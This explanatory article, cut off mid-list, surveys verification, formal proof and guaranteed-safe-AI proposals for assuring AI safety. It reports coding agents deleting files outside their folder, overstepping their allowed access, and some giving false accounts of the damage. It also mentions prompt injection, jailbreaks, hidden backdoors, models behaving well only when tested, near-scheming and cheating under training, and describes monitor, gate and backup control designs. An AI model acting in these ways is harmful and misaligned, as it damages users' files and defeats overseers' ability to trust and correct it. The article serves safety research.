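# Verification and proof in assuring that AI systems have the properties we want

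## Having a property, knowing that it holds, and proving it

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety, verification means establishing that an AI system has the properties its developer wants. A property is anything that can be true or false of a system or its output, such as "this chatbot does not deceive its users" or "this program never sends data outside the network". The idea comes from older fields. Makers of aircraft and medical devices have to satisfy strict certification rules, and computer scientists have proved that some conventional programs always do what their designers specified.

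Researchers disagree about how far AI developers should follow that example. The dispute matters most for systems that might become capable enough to seize resources or escape human control, where nobody may be able to undo a mistake. Does a developer succeed only by knowing, or even proving, that such a system is safe, or is it enough that the system is in fact safe, whatever anyone knows? It helps to keep four conditions apart:

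1. The system has the property.
2. The developer has good reason to believe that it does.
3. The developer can prove it.
4. People outside the company can check it.

### A coding agent and its folder

A coding agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) with tools that let it edit files and run commands on a user's computer. The user opens it in a project folder and gives it a task. Suppose the developer wants the agent never to delete a file outside that folder.

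Agents do fail at this. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and among those whose reach they could establish, 42 per cent involved harm outside the project folder. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory instead, because a bare "~" on the command line means that directory. These reports cannot give a failure rate, since nobody reports the sessions that go well.

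Suppose a small firm builds an agent in a hurry, tries it on three tasks and ships it. The agent happens never to delete anything outside a project folder for as long as anyone uses it, so the users lose nothing. The agent had the property, or at least behaved as if it did, but the firm had no good reason to believe this, and anyone who had read those reports would have been right to worry.

The hedge in that last sentence matters because "never" can cover only the sessions that actually take place, or every input that anyone could give the agent. An agent could go its whole life without wiping the drive, even though some input that nobody tried would have made it do so. Only the actual sessions affect the users' files. Proofs cover all possible inputs, or all inputs within some stated range, which is partly why they are so much harder to get.

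A more careful developer runs the agent on 10,000 varied tasks, logs every deletion and finds none outside the folder. If the agent had a 3 in 10,000 chance of failing on each task, a clean run that long would happen only about one time in twenty, so the developer has good reason, though not proof, to believe that the true rate is lower. This inference assumes that users' tasks resemble the test tasks. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the same point about self-driving cars in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A million safe miles supports a low estimate of the failure rate, but the estimate may no longer hold if human drivers get used to the cars and drive more aggressively around them. The estimate for the coding agent could similarly stop holding if an attacker hid instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a project file or a web page. Zhong and colleagues found this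 cause in 21 of their reports.

Better engineering can strengthen the developer's grounds for confidence without providing a proof. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user approves them. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the filesystem held the changes from the other 3 for the user's review. But an agent's own account of its work is poor evidence. Where the reports recorded how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent of cases and gave a false account in another 11 per cent.

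A belief can also be well supported and still be false. The agent with 10,000 clean tests may delete somebody's photographs on the next task, even though the developer had good reason to believe it wouldn't.

Suppose next that the developer sends every deletion through a small gatekeeper program that refuses any path outside the folder, and proves that the gatekeeper always does so. If the code and the proof stay inside the company, customers have only its word. Zhong and colleagues ran into a mild form of this when they compared six coding agents. Five came with default rules for filtering commands, and for four of those the researchers could give the size of the code. The rules of the fifth, about 150 of them, were closed to outsiders. (None of these filters came with a proof; the secrecy is the point of resemblance.)

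The developer could publish the gatekeeper and its proof together. Although finding a proof is hard, checking one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it. An outsider then needs to trust the checker and agree that the statement proved is the one worth proving. Outsiders can also check weaker evidence, for instance by rerunning the 10,000 tests, so outside checking does not require a proof.

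### What a proof is a proof of

Proving that the agent stays within its folder requires a specification, which is a precise statement of the property that is to hold. The specification "never deletes a file outside the folder" does not rule out leaving a file in place but cutting it down to zero bytes, which Zhong and colleagues found agents doing. An agent could therefore be proved to meet this specification and still destroy the user's work. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, describes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation (the actual code), and reality. There is a gap between each level and the next, and he considers these gaps a substantial difficulty for all formal methods.

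Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by machine, that a model of a system meets a specification. An ordinary test covers one input. A formal proof covers every input in a stated set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem:

$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x))$$

Here $f$ is the system, $X$ is the set of inputs under consideration, and $\psi$ is the specification that each output must satisfy. In practice, the software searches for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output violates $\psi$. If it finds one, the developer has a bug to fix, and if it can show that none exists, it has proved the property for all of $X$.

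The result is a guarantee, meaning a proved statement about behaviour. It may be a yes-or-no statement ("no input leads to a deletion outside the folder") or a bound on a probability ("this happens in at most one session in a million"). It holds only under stated assumptions, many of which concern the world outside the system. A coding agent outputs text, and whether a file is deleted depends on what the computer does with that text, as in the case of the "~" file. A world model is a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without one, a proof can relate inputs only to outputs, not to outcomes.

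Even if a proof is flawless, an imperfect world model weakens its guarantee, sometimes by an amount that one can calculate. Dalrymple and colleagues work through a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. A property proved relative to the model then holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a session of 500 steps with an error chance of one in a thousand per step, that lower bound is about 61 per cent.

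A verifier is a procedure that checks a system or an output against a specification, and it is sound if it never certifies something that lacks the property. (A model is sound in a related sense if its stated bounds always contain what really happens.) Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound. It is harder to build a sound verifier that still certifies things that have the property. Verifiers are also programs with bugs of their own, and when one certifies a hard case as safe, there is often no independent answer to check it against. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on a yearly contest between such tools, describes a set of test problems designed to expose such bugs. Every problem has a counterexample, sometimes one made deliberately hard to find, so a tool that reports "verified"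 probably has a bug.

A verifier that is sound in theory can also be unsound in practice. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, observe that verifiers analyse networks as if arithmetic were exact, while real computers round their numbers in ways that depend on details such as the order of additions. They built networks that detect these details and change their behaviour in response, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Because the networks were deliberately adversarial, the experiment shows that the problem exists but not how often it would matter by accident.

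### Verification as justified confidence

People have no proof of most things they are confident about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* (2024), therefore uses "verification" broadly to mean reaching justified confidence that a property holds, by whatever means. In this sense, everybody has already verified that no giant pot of green spaghetti is floating on the far side of the sun, although nobody has gone to look. Carlsmith concedes that this is not standard usage, since verifying something in everyday speech involves checking it, and in computer science the word often implies a proof. He keeps the broad sense because he thinks justified confidence is what people usually care about.

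Using "verification" this broadly can cause misunderstanding, since two people can agree that verification matters while one means a theorem and the other a good track record. Saying "formal verification" when proof is meant avoids this. Unverified reliance means going ahead without justified confidence that a needed property holds, as the firm did when it shipped its agent after three tasks. Carlsmith calls this a "cross-your-fingers" strategy.

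Carlsmith also distinguishes two places to look for justification. Output-focused checking justifies trust in a result by examining the result itself, as when a user compares the files on the disk before and after the agent's session.

Process-focused checking justifies trust in a result by examining what produced it. Users do this when they rely on the agent's record in earlier sessions or on what is known about its training.

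Most real checking mixes the two. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith imagines reviewing an employee's code carefully enough to catch innocent mistakes but not bugs hidden on purpose. The review can still be good enough if there is separate reason to think the employee isn't hiding anything. Checks by outsiders need similar support. In the 2024 notes, an independent auditor's word that a solar cell works counts as evidence about the cell, but the word of an auditor whom the manufacturer funds and staffs does not.

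### Why trained networks are a harder case

Programmers write conventional software line by line, usually from a description of what it should do, and a reviewer can check the code against that description. A neural network, the kind of program inside today's language models, is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose effect depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. No design document states what each weight is for, so a reviewer has no such description to check the network against.

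It can be hard to tell whether even a tiny network has a given property. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compares two networks, each with two inputs, three units in the middle and one output. The weights of the first are all 1, −1 or 0, and a line of algebra shows that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −0.1, and Bollig remarks that its function is less clear. It returns 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. These three results suggest that it also computes the larger input, at least approximately, but for −5 and −3 it returns 0.07, when the larger input is −3. Anyone can work this out by hand for a network with so few weights, but current language models have billions.

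It is possible in principle to prove properties of such networks because, as Bollig says, a network follows a precise sequence of instructions, much as a program does. But the properties are often hard to specify. To prove that an image classifier recognises dogs, someone would have to define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a dog, and with such a definition they would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore tend to prove narrower properties. The most studied is local robustness, which requires a classifier that labels a picture $x_0$ correctly to give the same label to every picture $x$ with $\|x - x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon$, that is, to every picture within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. A classifier can be locally robust around a thousand photographs and still mislabel a different one.

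The coding agent is partly learned and partly written, and its folder rule is unusually easy to enforce because a conventional program can control the model's access to the disk, whatever the model does. No such program is available for "does not deceive its users", and even the evidence short of proof is more indirect for that property. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch whether it does. Researchers have to measure stand-ins, such as scores on honesty tests, and then judge how much those bear on the real question. Stand-ins that share an assumption may also all be wrong together, so ten encouraging results can be much weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent.

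### Four views

The dispute is partly about what counts as success and partly about what a developer should require before going ahead, so a person can hold more than one of these views.

- Dalrymple and colleagues hold that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems need a proof or a quantitative guarantee, which they would obtain from a world model, a specification and a verifier working together.
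- Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), defines success by what happens, so that a system which in fact has the needed properties is enough, whether or not anyone has verified them.
- Hatfield-Dodds regards formal verification as useful but thinks that demands for proofs of AI safety expect far more of it than it can deliver.
- On a fourth view, the right standard is graded confidence, with the strength of the evidence that a developer must show rising with the harm that a failure could do.

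## The view that developers need proof or a quantitative guarantee

People who hold this view think some AI systems will be too dangerous to run unless the developer has a proof of safety, or at least a calculated limit on the risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, put forward an early and blunt version. MIRI worked on "Friendly AI", its name for a highly capable AI that reliably acts in people's interests, and expected such a system to improve its own design. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, summed up the institute's message in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work."

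### Why MIRI wanted proofs

The other half of Muehlhauser's slogan is that a proved system *might* work, and he spends most of the article warning against trusting the word "provable". In 1979 Michael Rabin showed that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption system could also efficiently factor very large numbers. Cryptographers believe that factoring is hard, but nobody has proved it. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen, which Rabin's formal requirements didn't cover. In 2009 researchers broke a "provably secure" digital signature scheme whose four-page proof contained a mistake.

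Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, gave a reason for insisting on proof in a 2005 mailing-list message that Muehlhauser reprinted. He considered an AI that rewrites its own code many times. Suppose each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging the system's goals. The chance that the goals survive 1,000 rewrites is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent, and for 10,000 rewrites it is below one in 20,000. Yudkowsky argued that if the axioms behind a proof are consistent, a proof with ten thousand steps is as reliable as one with ten, because "there are no independent sources of failure". He did not claim that proofs are certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent. He compared the task with processor design, where no known algorithm could prove a chip correct unaided, but people can supply the intermediate results and have a computer check the finished proof.

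This is a good argument for using proof to preserve a property through a long series of changes, but a much weaker one for thinking the property was the right one to preserve. If the specification leaves something out, correct proofs will preserve the omission through every rewrite. The argument also doesn't justify the word "definitely", since an unproved system could keep the property by luck, and the problem doesn't arise in this form for a system that never rewrites itself.

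MIRI denied that it was promising a "provably Friendly" AI. Its staff tried to avoid such phrases, and Muehlhauser could not find Yudkowsky using that one, although he later added some similar phrases from 2008, including "provably correct Friendly AI". He thought Yudkowsky had meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, which would raise confidence in it, rather than proofs about its behaviour in the physical world. Muehlhauser did not expect anyone to verify an entire system, but thought developers might design only the top layer of control so that they could prove things about it. *MIRI's Approach* called extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient", because developers would also need to understand why the system's search for solutions should produce only satisfactory ones.

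### How small the risk would have to be

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, quantified the safety that such systems would need. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with at least human ability across most kinds of intellectual work.) He borrowed a rule from the design of radioactive equipment: keep emissions several orders of magnitude below natural background radiation, so that the added danger is negligible compared with dangers people already live with. For human extinction, he took the natural background to be the five great mass extinctions of the past half billion years. The conference version of the paper concluded that a system would need a failure rate below $10^{-63}$ per logical operation. The published version set the limit at one error in $10^{64}$.

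Kornai argued that nothing physical comes close to this. Physicists know one property of the electron to about one part in $10^{12}$, which is exceptionally precise, and adding one more digit to a typical constant takes at least two decades. He concluded that only mathematics could supply the guarantee. For example, an AI cannot square the circle with ruler and compass, however clever it is, because this has been proved impossible.

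Mathematicians make mistakes too. Kornai estimated that at least one in a million mathematics and physics papers contains faulty reasoning, based on three documented errors and a generous count of three million papers. Computers can check proofs that people have formalised, but in 2014 formalising them was slow. Fifteen people, many working part-time, took six years to formalise one theorem about finite groups whose original proof fills 255 pages. Kornai therefore preferred short proofs. He imagined a bet in which mathematicians would each receive $100 if the proof of a famous classification theorem, scattered over 20,000 pages, is free of errors, and would die instantly if it isn't. He expected few to accept, but he thought that most people who know the proof of Sylow's first theorem, which two people formalised in two weeks, would gladly bet their lives on it.

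Yudkowsky's point about long proofs seems to hold despite this, if a computer checks every step. Kornai himself credits machine checking with settling the last doubts about the four-colour theorem, whose proof is far too long for a person to check by hand. People must still read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it depends on, which could also be long for a claim about an AI's behaviour.

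Kornai proposed turning an ethical argument into a formally verified proof. The philosopher Alan Gewirth had argued in 1978 that any agent which acts on purposes and reasons about its actions must respect the freedom and well-being of other such agents, or else contradict itself. Kornai conceded that an AI might not recognise humans as agents of this kind, and that agents often live with contradictions. The second concession is serious because an AI could violate Gewirth's principle simply by being inconsistent, whereas it cannot square the circle whatever it believes.

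The case for Kornai's limit of one error in $10^{64}$ is also weaker than it looks, because the precision of a measurement is not a failure rate. Engineers routinely build reliable machines from imprecise parts by adding spares and checks. An AI with a perfect proof would still run on physical hardware, and Kornai acknowledges that a large enough burst of gamma rays can always reset some of its memory. A proof would therefore not be enough to meet the limit if it applied to the whole machine. His argument still supports the more modest point that the tolerable risk of extinction may be far smaller than any test could demonstrate.

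### Proof against a capable adversary

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro base their case on the threat from adversaries, so it depends less on any particular number. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they distinguish a world with AGI that "turns out to be safe" from one in which people have extremely high confidence that it is safe. They want that confidence, and think only proof can provide it when an AI, or someone using one, is actively looking for weaknesses. Such an adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate what people believe, but it cannot prove a false theorem as long as the axioms and the checking program are sound.

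This lets people get useful work out of an AI that they do not trust. In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, a neural network first learns how to do a task. People write the specification, with help from AI. An AI then turns what the network has learned into ordinary code, either by writing the code directly or by studying the network's internal workings. It also produces a proof that the code meets the specification. AI may write the code and the proof, but never the checker. In 1998, the computer scientist George Necula introduced the idea of shipping a program with its proof, under the name "proof-carrying code". Tegmark and Omohundro would add hardware that will not run powerful programs without such a proof. They expect that most powerful deployed systems would no longer be neural networks, and they accept that this is controversial.

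They illustrate this with a terrorist group that wants to use AI to design and release a virus. Under their scheme, an AI would not produce the design without a proof that it was safe for humans, computer chips would not run an uncertified AI, DNA synthesis machines would not make the sequence, and drones would not take off to spread it. The attackers would have to get past all of these checks.

Tegmark and Omohundro call this "the only path to controllable AGI" in their paper's subtitle. They base part of the argument for "only" on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every model of those axioms, meaning every situation they allow. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated in some way, and a powerful AI may well find out how.

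The theorem concerns whether a proof exists, not whether anyone has found one. A finite system can be safe even though the shortest proof is too long for anyone to write down, so the lack of a known proof does not show that the system is flawed. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that the axioms leave out. For example, some attackers have broken encryption by measuring a computer's power use, which security proofs usually ignore.

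Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could in theory be provably safe without anyone writing down the proofs. They reply that people would then have to decide without a guarantee, using evidence that an adversary could have faked. This reply supports their case better than Gödel's theorem does, because it gives a reason to want to know that infrastructure is safe, as well as for it to be safe. It supports proof most clearly where an adversary could control the other evidence. But the same adversary might also influence the specification, since Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to help people write it.

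They would put the burden of proof on developers, much as drug companies must satisfy a regulator before they can sell a new medicine. They also say supporters of other approaches should explain how those approaches "guarantee success". Someone who thinks very good odds are enough would not accept that demand, since it assumes a guarantee is required. Drug regulators rely on clinical trials and do not ask for such guarantees.

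### The argument for a quantitative guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues, whose seventeen authors include both Tegmark and Omohundro, make a more qualified case. They call their proposal "guaranteed safe AI". Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Some AI systems will be at least as dangerous as aircraft or nuclear power plants, and should meet standards at least as strict.
2. People or other AIs will deliberately look for ways to make these systems fail.
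3. The possible inputs are too many and too changeable for tests to cover.
4. Developers should have to show that a system is safe, rather than others having to show that it is dangerous.

They conclude that, above some level of risk or capability, a developer needs a quantitative safety guarantee. For the most capable systems, they expect this guarantee to require a world model.

To support the comparison with other industries, they point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence for the value of theory but weaker evidence for formal proof, because bridge engineers reduced failures with structural calculations and safety margins rather than machine-checked theorems.

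Proponents of this view have more direct evidence about adversaries and testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Researchers have also shown that someone can plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A model might even recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume that future inputs will differ from the test inputs, because powerful AI will itself create new situations.

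Premise 4 turns these doubts about testing into a rule for developers. Proponents of this view say that in other safety-critical industries, a developer has to state the assumptions behind its safety estimate, and the regulator can then challenge them. Failing to find a problem does not meet this standard.

Together the premises make a good case that testing alone is not enough for the most dangerous systems. They do not show that a better guarantee is available or that an unproved system must be unsafe. So the argument is best read as a rule about when a developer may go ahead. Without an adequate guarantee, the developer should not run the system, even if it would have caused no harm. Whether that rule is right depends partly on what would be lost by waiting, which the premises do not cover.

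The paper also allows more kinds of evidence than the word "guaranteed" suggests. A safety argument can rest on experiments, theory or both. For example, if two safeguards each fail at most once in $n$ cases and their failures are independent, both will fail together at most once in $n^2$ cases. The paper recommends working on tests that need few resources and on ambitious proofs at the same time, because nobody knows how soon dangerous systems will arrive.

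### From a proposed action to a permitted one

In operation, a system with a world model, a specification and a verifier would work roughly like this:

1. Researchers build a world model of the AI's surroundings.
2. They write a specification of which effects on those surroundings are acceptable.
3. The AI proposes an output, such as an action, a plan or a piece of code.
4. The verifier works out whether the output meets the specification according to the world model.
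5. A gate lets the output through only if the verifier approves it.
6. While the system runs, a monitor compares events with the world model's predictions.
7. If they disagree, a trusted backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state.

The AI in step 3 can be an opaque neural network, because the guarantee does not depend on understanding how it arrived at its proposal. This plan requires each output to pass the verifier, whereas earlier plans for "boxing" a dangerous AI mostly restricted the channels through which it could affect the world.

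The backup is needed because switching a system off can itself be dangerous, as it would be for the controller of a moving car. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car's backup should follow fewer safety rules and rely on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Developers can also approve a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This shortens the period the verifier has to consider.

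The authors suggest building a separate model of the world, instead of proving things about the AI directly, because a model of the relevant part of the world may be simpler than the AI that acts in it. They compare this to chess, whose rules are far simpler than any program that plays it well. They treat this as an open empirical question, and say that for some tasks it may be easier to make the AI itself understandable and prove things about it.

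Their formal definition treats an AI as a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule that chooses an action given everything observed and done so far. The world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification $\varphi$ gives each policy a score in that model:

$$\varphi(\pi, m) \in [0,1]$$

The score could be the probability that the policy never breaks a certain rule. The verifier calculates or estimates this probability, and the system qualifies if the result falls within an agreed range.

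Using a set of distributions lets developers represent what they don't know. Nobody can accurately predict what a pedestrian will do, but developers can list everything a pedestrian might do in the model and have the verifier check each possibility. A broader list makes the guarantee safer, but it also makes it harder for any useful action to pass.

### A temperature controller

Suppose that a controller must keep the temperature of a tank at or below 50 degrees over the next two steps. The temperature starts at 44. At each step the controller's action adds a fixed amount $a$, and a disturbance $w_t$ from outside adds or removes at most 1 degree:

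$$T_{t+1} = T_t + a + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 1$$

This equation is the world model, and the specification is that neither $T_1$ nor $T_2$ exceeds 50. The verifier has to check the worst case, in which both disturbances add a full degree.

For an action that adds 3 degrees per step, the worst case is $44 + 2(3) + 2(1) = 52$. The verifier rejects it, even though the temperature would end at exactly 50 without the disturbance. For an action that adds 1.5 degrees per step, the worst case is $44 + 2(1.5) + 2(1) = 49$, so the verifier allows it.

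This caution can rule out actions that would usually stay within the limit. An action that adds 2.5 degrees per step could lead to 51 degrees, so the verifier would reject it too. Yet if the disturbances were independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1, the action would break the limit only one time in eight. A developer willing to accept that risk could write a specification about probabilities instead, but would have to justify the extra assumptions about the disturbances.

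The guarantee for the permitted action depends on the disturbance never exceeding 1 degree per step. It also depends on the starting temperature being right and the heater following the controller's commands. If the disturbance were 2 degrees at each step, the temperature would reach 51 degrees, and the tank would be too hot even though the proof was still mathematically correct.

Runtime monitoring could help in this case. With the permitted action, the model predicts a temperature between 44.5 and 46.5 after the first step. A reading of 47.5 would show that the disturbance had been 2 degrees and the model was wrong. If the backup then turned off the heat, a second disturbance of 2 degrees would bring the tank to 49.5, which is still within the limit. But a single disturbance of 5 degrees would push the temperature to 50.5 on the first step, before the monitor had a reading to compare with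 the prediction.

### How strong a guarantee has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The levels do not correspond across components, so a level 3 world model has no special connection with a level 3 verifier.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design | None | No quantitative guarantee |
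| 1 | An opaque simulator that developers have trained | A pool of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which developers can check against human-made ones | Ordinary language, with an opaque AI to interpret it | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Random variations on a test template |
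| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated attacks that use the system's responses |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI writes and humans audit | Automated attacks that also use its internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
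| 7 | | Everything that humans might want, in every context | A similar search that starts with the likeliest problems |
| 8 | | | A similar search that also measures how much it has not yet covered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof concise enough for people to read and check |

They require a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. Their general definition also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computing time. Even if such a guarantee is true, a developer could learn very little from it about a system due to go into use next month.

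They regard level 9 as sufficient for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the checking program, not the proof. They are closer to Yudkowsky than to Kornai, who wanted people to be able to check the proof themselves.

Engineers might also mix levels within one system, with a very rigorous model of its sensors and a much rougher one of the people around it. They have already built adequate world models by hand for some aircraft controllers, whose surroundings they know well or can control. For something as complicated as the economy, an AI would probably have to help build the model. Specifications also vary in difficulty. Keeping a robot from colliding with things is fairly easy to formalise, while stopping a chatbot from giving harmful advice would require a definition of harm and a detailed model of what people do with advice. Critics doubt that anyone can produce adequate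 models and specifications for tasks of that kind.

Dalrymple and colleagues think the approach can be useful before developers solve the hardest cases. They suggest starting with DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. They also describe translating a program into another language, where the specification is that the new program does the same thing as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security hole. The world model for this task needs to cover only the program's permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. A publicly funded British research programme has since taken up their framework.

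Nobody can yet give such guarantees for the most capable general systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes quantitative limits on risk, like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, as a possible foundation for safe AI, but says that current methods cannot provide strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. Research on the separate components continues. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their surroundings that a verifier can analyse, and correct it as they go. It cites earlier research in which a learned model's error could be measured. A verifier can allow for an error only if given its possible size. If the temperature controller's designers knew to expect a disturbance of 2 degrees, they could make the controller cope with it, but they would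 have to choose a gentler action.

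## The view that having the property is enough

In 2024 Carlsmith argued that, strictly speaking, things can go well without anyone verifying that an AI is safe. For him, going well meant that people avoid a takeover by AI systems and get the main benefits of superintelligent AI, which is AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Whether that happens depends on what the systems do. Suppose a company asks such an AI to design a solar cell, and the AI could seize the company's computers but would choose not to. The company gets its design and keeps control of its computers whether its engineers have a proof that the AI is safe, a long record of tests or only a hunch.

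Carlsmith called it scary to rely on AI systems without verification, though he suspected that this would be common, and he did not recommend trusting hunches. He gave several reasons why verification still matters, but argued that these are reasons for wanting to know that a system is safe, which is separate from whether it is safe.

### What success requires and what acting requires

The argument rests on a distinction between two conditions. A success condition is a fact about the system, namely that it has the properties it needs. A decision condition is a fact about the evidence, namely that what the developer knows makes it reasonable to go ahead. Write $S$ for "the system has the property" and $E$ for everything the developer knows. Success requires $S$ to be true. Reasonable action requires something like

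$$P(S \mid E) \ge t$$

where $t$ is a threshold that depends on what people stand to gain and lose.

A firm can meet the success condition without meeting the decision condition, because $E$ can stay the same while $S$ varies. Suppose a second firm ships a coding agent after three clean tasks, as the hasty firm did earlier, but its agent soon deletes files outside the project folder. Both firms had the same evidence, so if shipping was reckless for one, it was reckless for both, even though only the second harmed anyone. A firm can also meet the decision condition but not the success condition, as when a well-tested agent goes wrong on its next task.

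MIRI's slogan that an unproved system "definitely won't work" is about the success condition, so the possibility that such a system works by luck counts against it. Dalrymple and colleagues mainly propose a decision condition, and Carlsmith's argument does not apply to that.

### Whether "solving alignment" should include proof

Some people might prefer to define "solving the alignment problem" so that it includes a proof. On this definition, if developers built superintelligent AIs without proofs, and people used them for a century to cure diseases without the AIs ever turning on anybody, the problem would still be unsolved. This is a coherent use of "solving", since a pupil who guesses the right answer has not solved the equation. But it makes solving the problem different from avoiding the catastrophe. Whether avoiding the catastrophe requires a proof is a factual question that a definition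 can't settle, so anyone who uses this definition needs a separate argument that it does.

Carlsmith left proof out of the revised definition he published in 2025. He counts the problem as solved if people have

1. avoided losing control to AI systems,
2. gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence,
3. built superintelligent agents, and
4. become able to draw out those agents' main beneficial capabilities safely.

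He does not require anyone to verify that they have done this. In 2024 he had listed verification as one component of a safety goal, alongside competitiveness and scaling. In 2025 he discussed but did not adopt five stricter standards, including permanent safety, safety for AIs of every level of capability, and AIs that completely share the values people would hold after ideal reflection. He did not discuss requiring proof.

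His definition is also weak in that one developer could solve the problem in his sense while a rogue AI that somebody else built is already about to take control. So "solved" does not mean that everybody is safe, with or without a proof.

The access condition is a small problem for the view that only the facts about the system matter. Carlsmith counts people as having access to the benefits if they could use the AI to get them, whether or not they choose to. A company that has built a safe superintelligence, but keeps it switched off because it has no evidence that the AI is safe, arguably meets all four conditions. Yet a patient waiting for a cancer drug is no better off than if the company had failed.

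Confidence becomes more prominent in a later essay of the series, where Carlsmith considers how developers might control an AI's motivations. He thinks they need a mature science of how AIs generalise, meaning how training on one set of situations affects behaviour in others. He wants it to let them predict and control behaviour in new, dangerous situations with very high reliability. This is consistent with his definition, because the predictions are a means to success rather than part of it. Developers need them to decide whether to go ahead and to steer the system towards safety.

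### How an unproved system might turn out safe

The mere possibility of success without assurance means little, because many very unlikely things are possible. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, made a stronger claim in *Success without dignity* (2023). He considered a future in which the research field concerned with catastrophic risk from misaligned AI does not grow in size or influence and makes no very surprising discoveries. Even then, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10 per cent. He argued that the burden of proof lies with anyone who is certain of disaster, since a takeover is a fairly specific event and his assumptions leave most of the future open. This is a fair reply to people who are certain, but it does not by itself justify the 10 per cent figure, so he also described how success might come about.

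Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of human text. They then use reinforcement learning to make the behaviour human judges reward more likely. Karnofsky thought that a model might learn many humanlike concepts from the text, including "do what the supervisor is hoping I'll do" and "fool the supervisor into thinking I did well". But fooling people could be hard under even basic audits, and it could conflict with other habits the model has learned. In that case, a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to make the model helpful in the way its developers intend.

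He thought the danger would grow if models could earn more reward by deceiving their supervisors, or if developers rewarded the results of long tasks without checking the steps. Developers had trained the most capable models of early 2023 mostly on text prediction, with very little reinforcement learning. He guessed this would change for the worse. Developers have since used far more reinforcement learning, including on long tasks, so his argument is weaker for today's systems than for the ones he described.

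Other evidence counts against good behaviour by default. Carlsmith observes that developers find it very hard to make models behave well robustly, even when the models are capable of it and people can easily tell whether they are doing it. Users can still talk models into breaking their rules. Researchers have also seen behaviour that comes close to scheming, in which an AI misleads people about how it would behave as part of a plan to gain power. But he also points out that flawed training need not lead to catastrophe, since an AI whose training rewarded cheating would not necessarily try to kill everyone as soon as it could.

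Karnofsky also went beyond the training of a single model. He expected that if safe AIs of roughly human ability came to outnumber dangerous ones, people could use them to find better safety methods, to persuade governments of the danger, or to repair the security holes that a rogue AI would exploit. He listed three objections to this picture:

- AIs might become far more capable than their supervisors too quickly.
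- Human-level ability might be hard to get without ambitious goals that conflict with ours.
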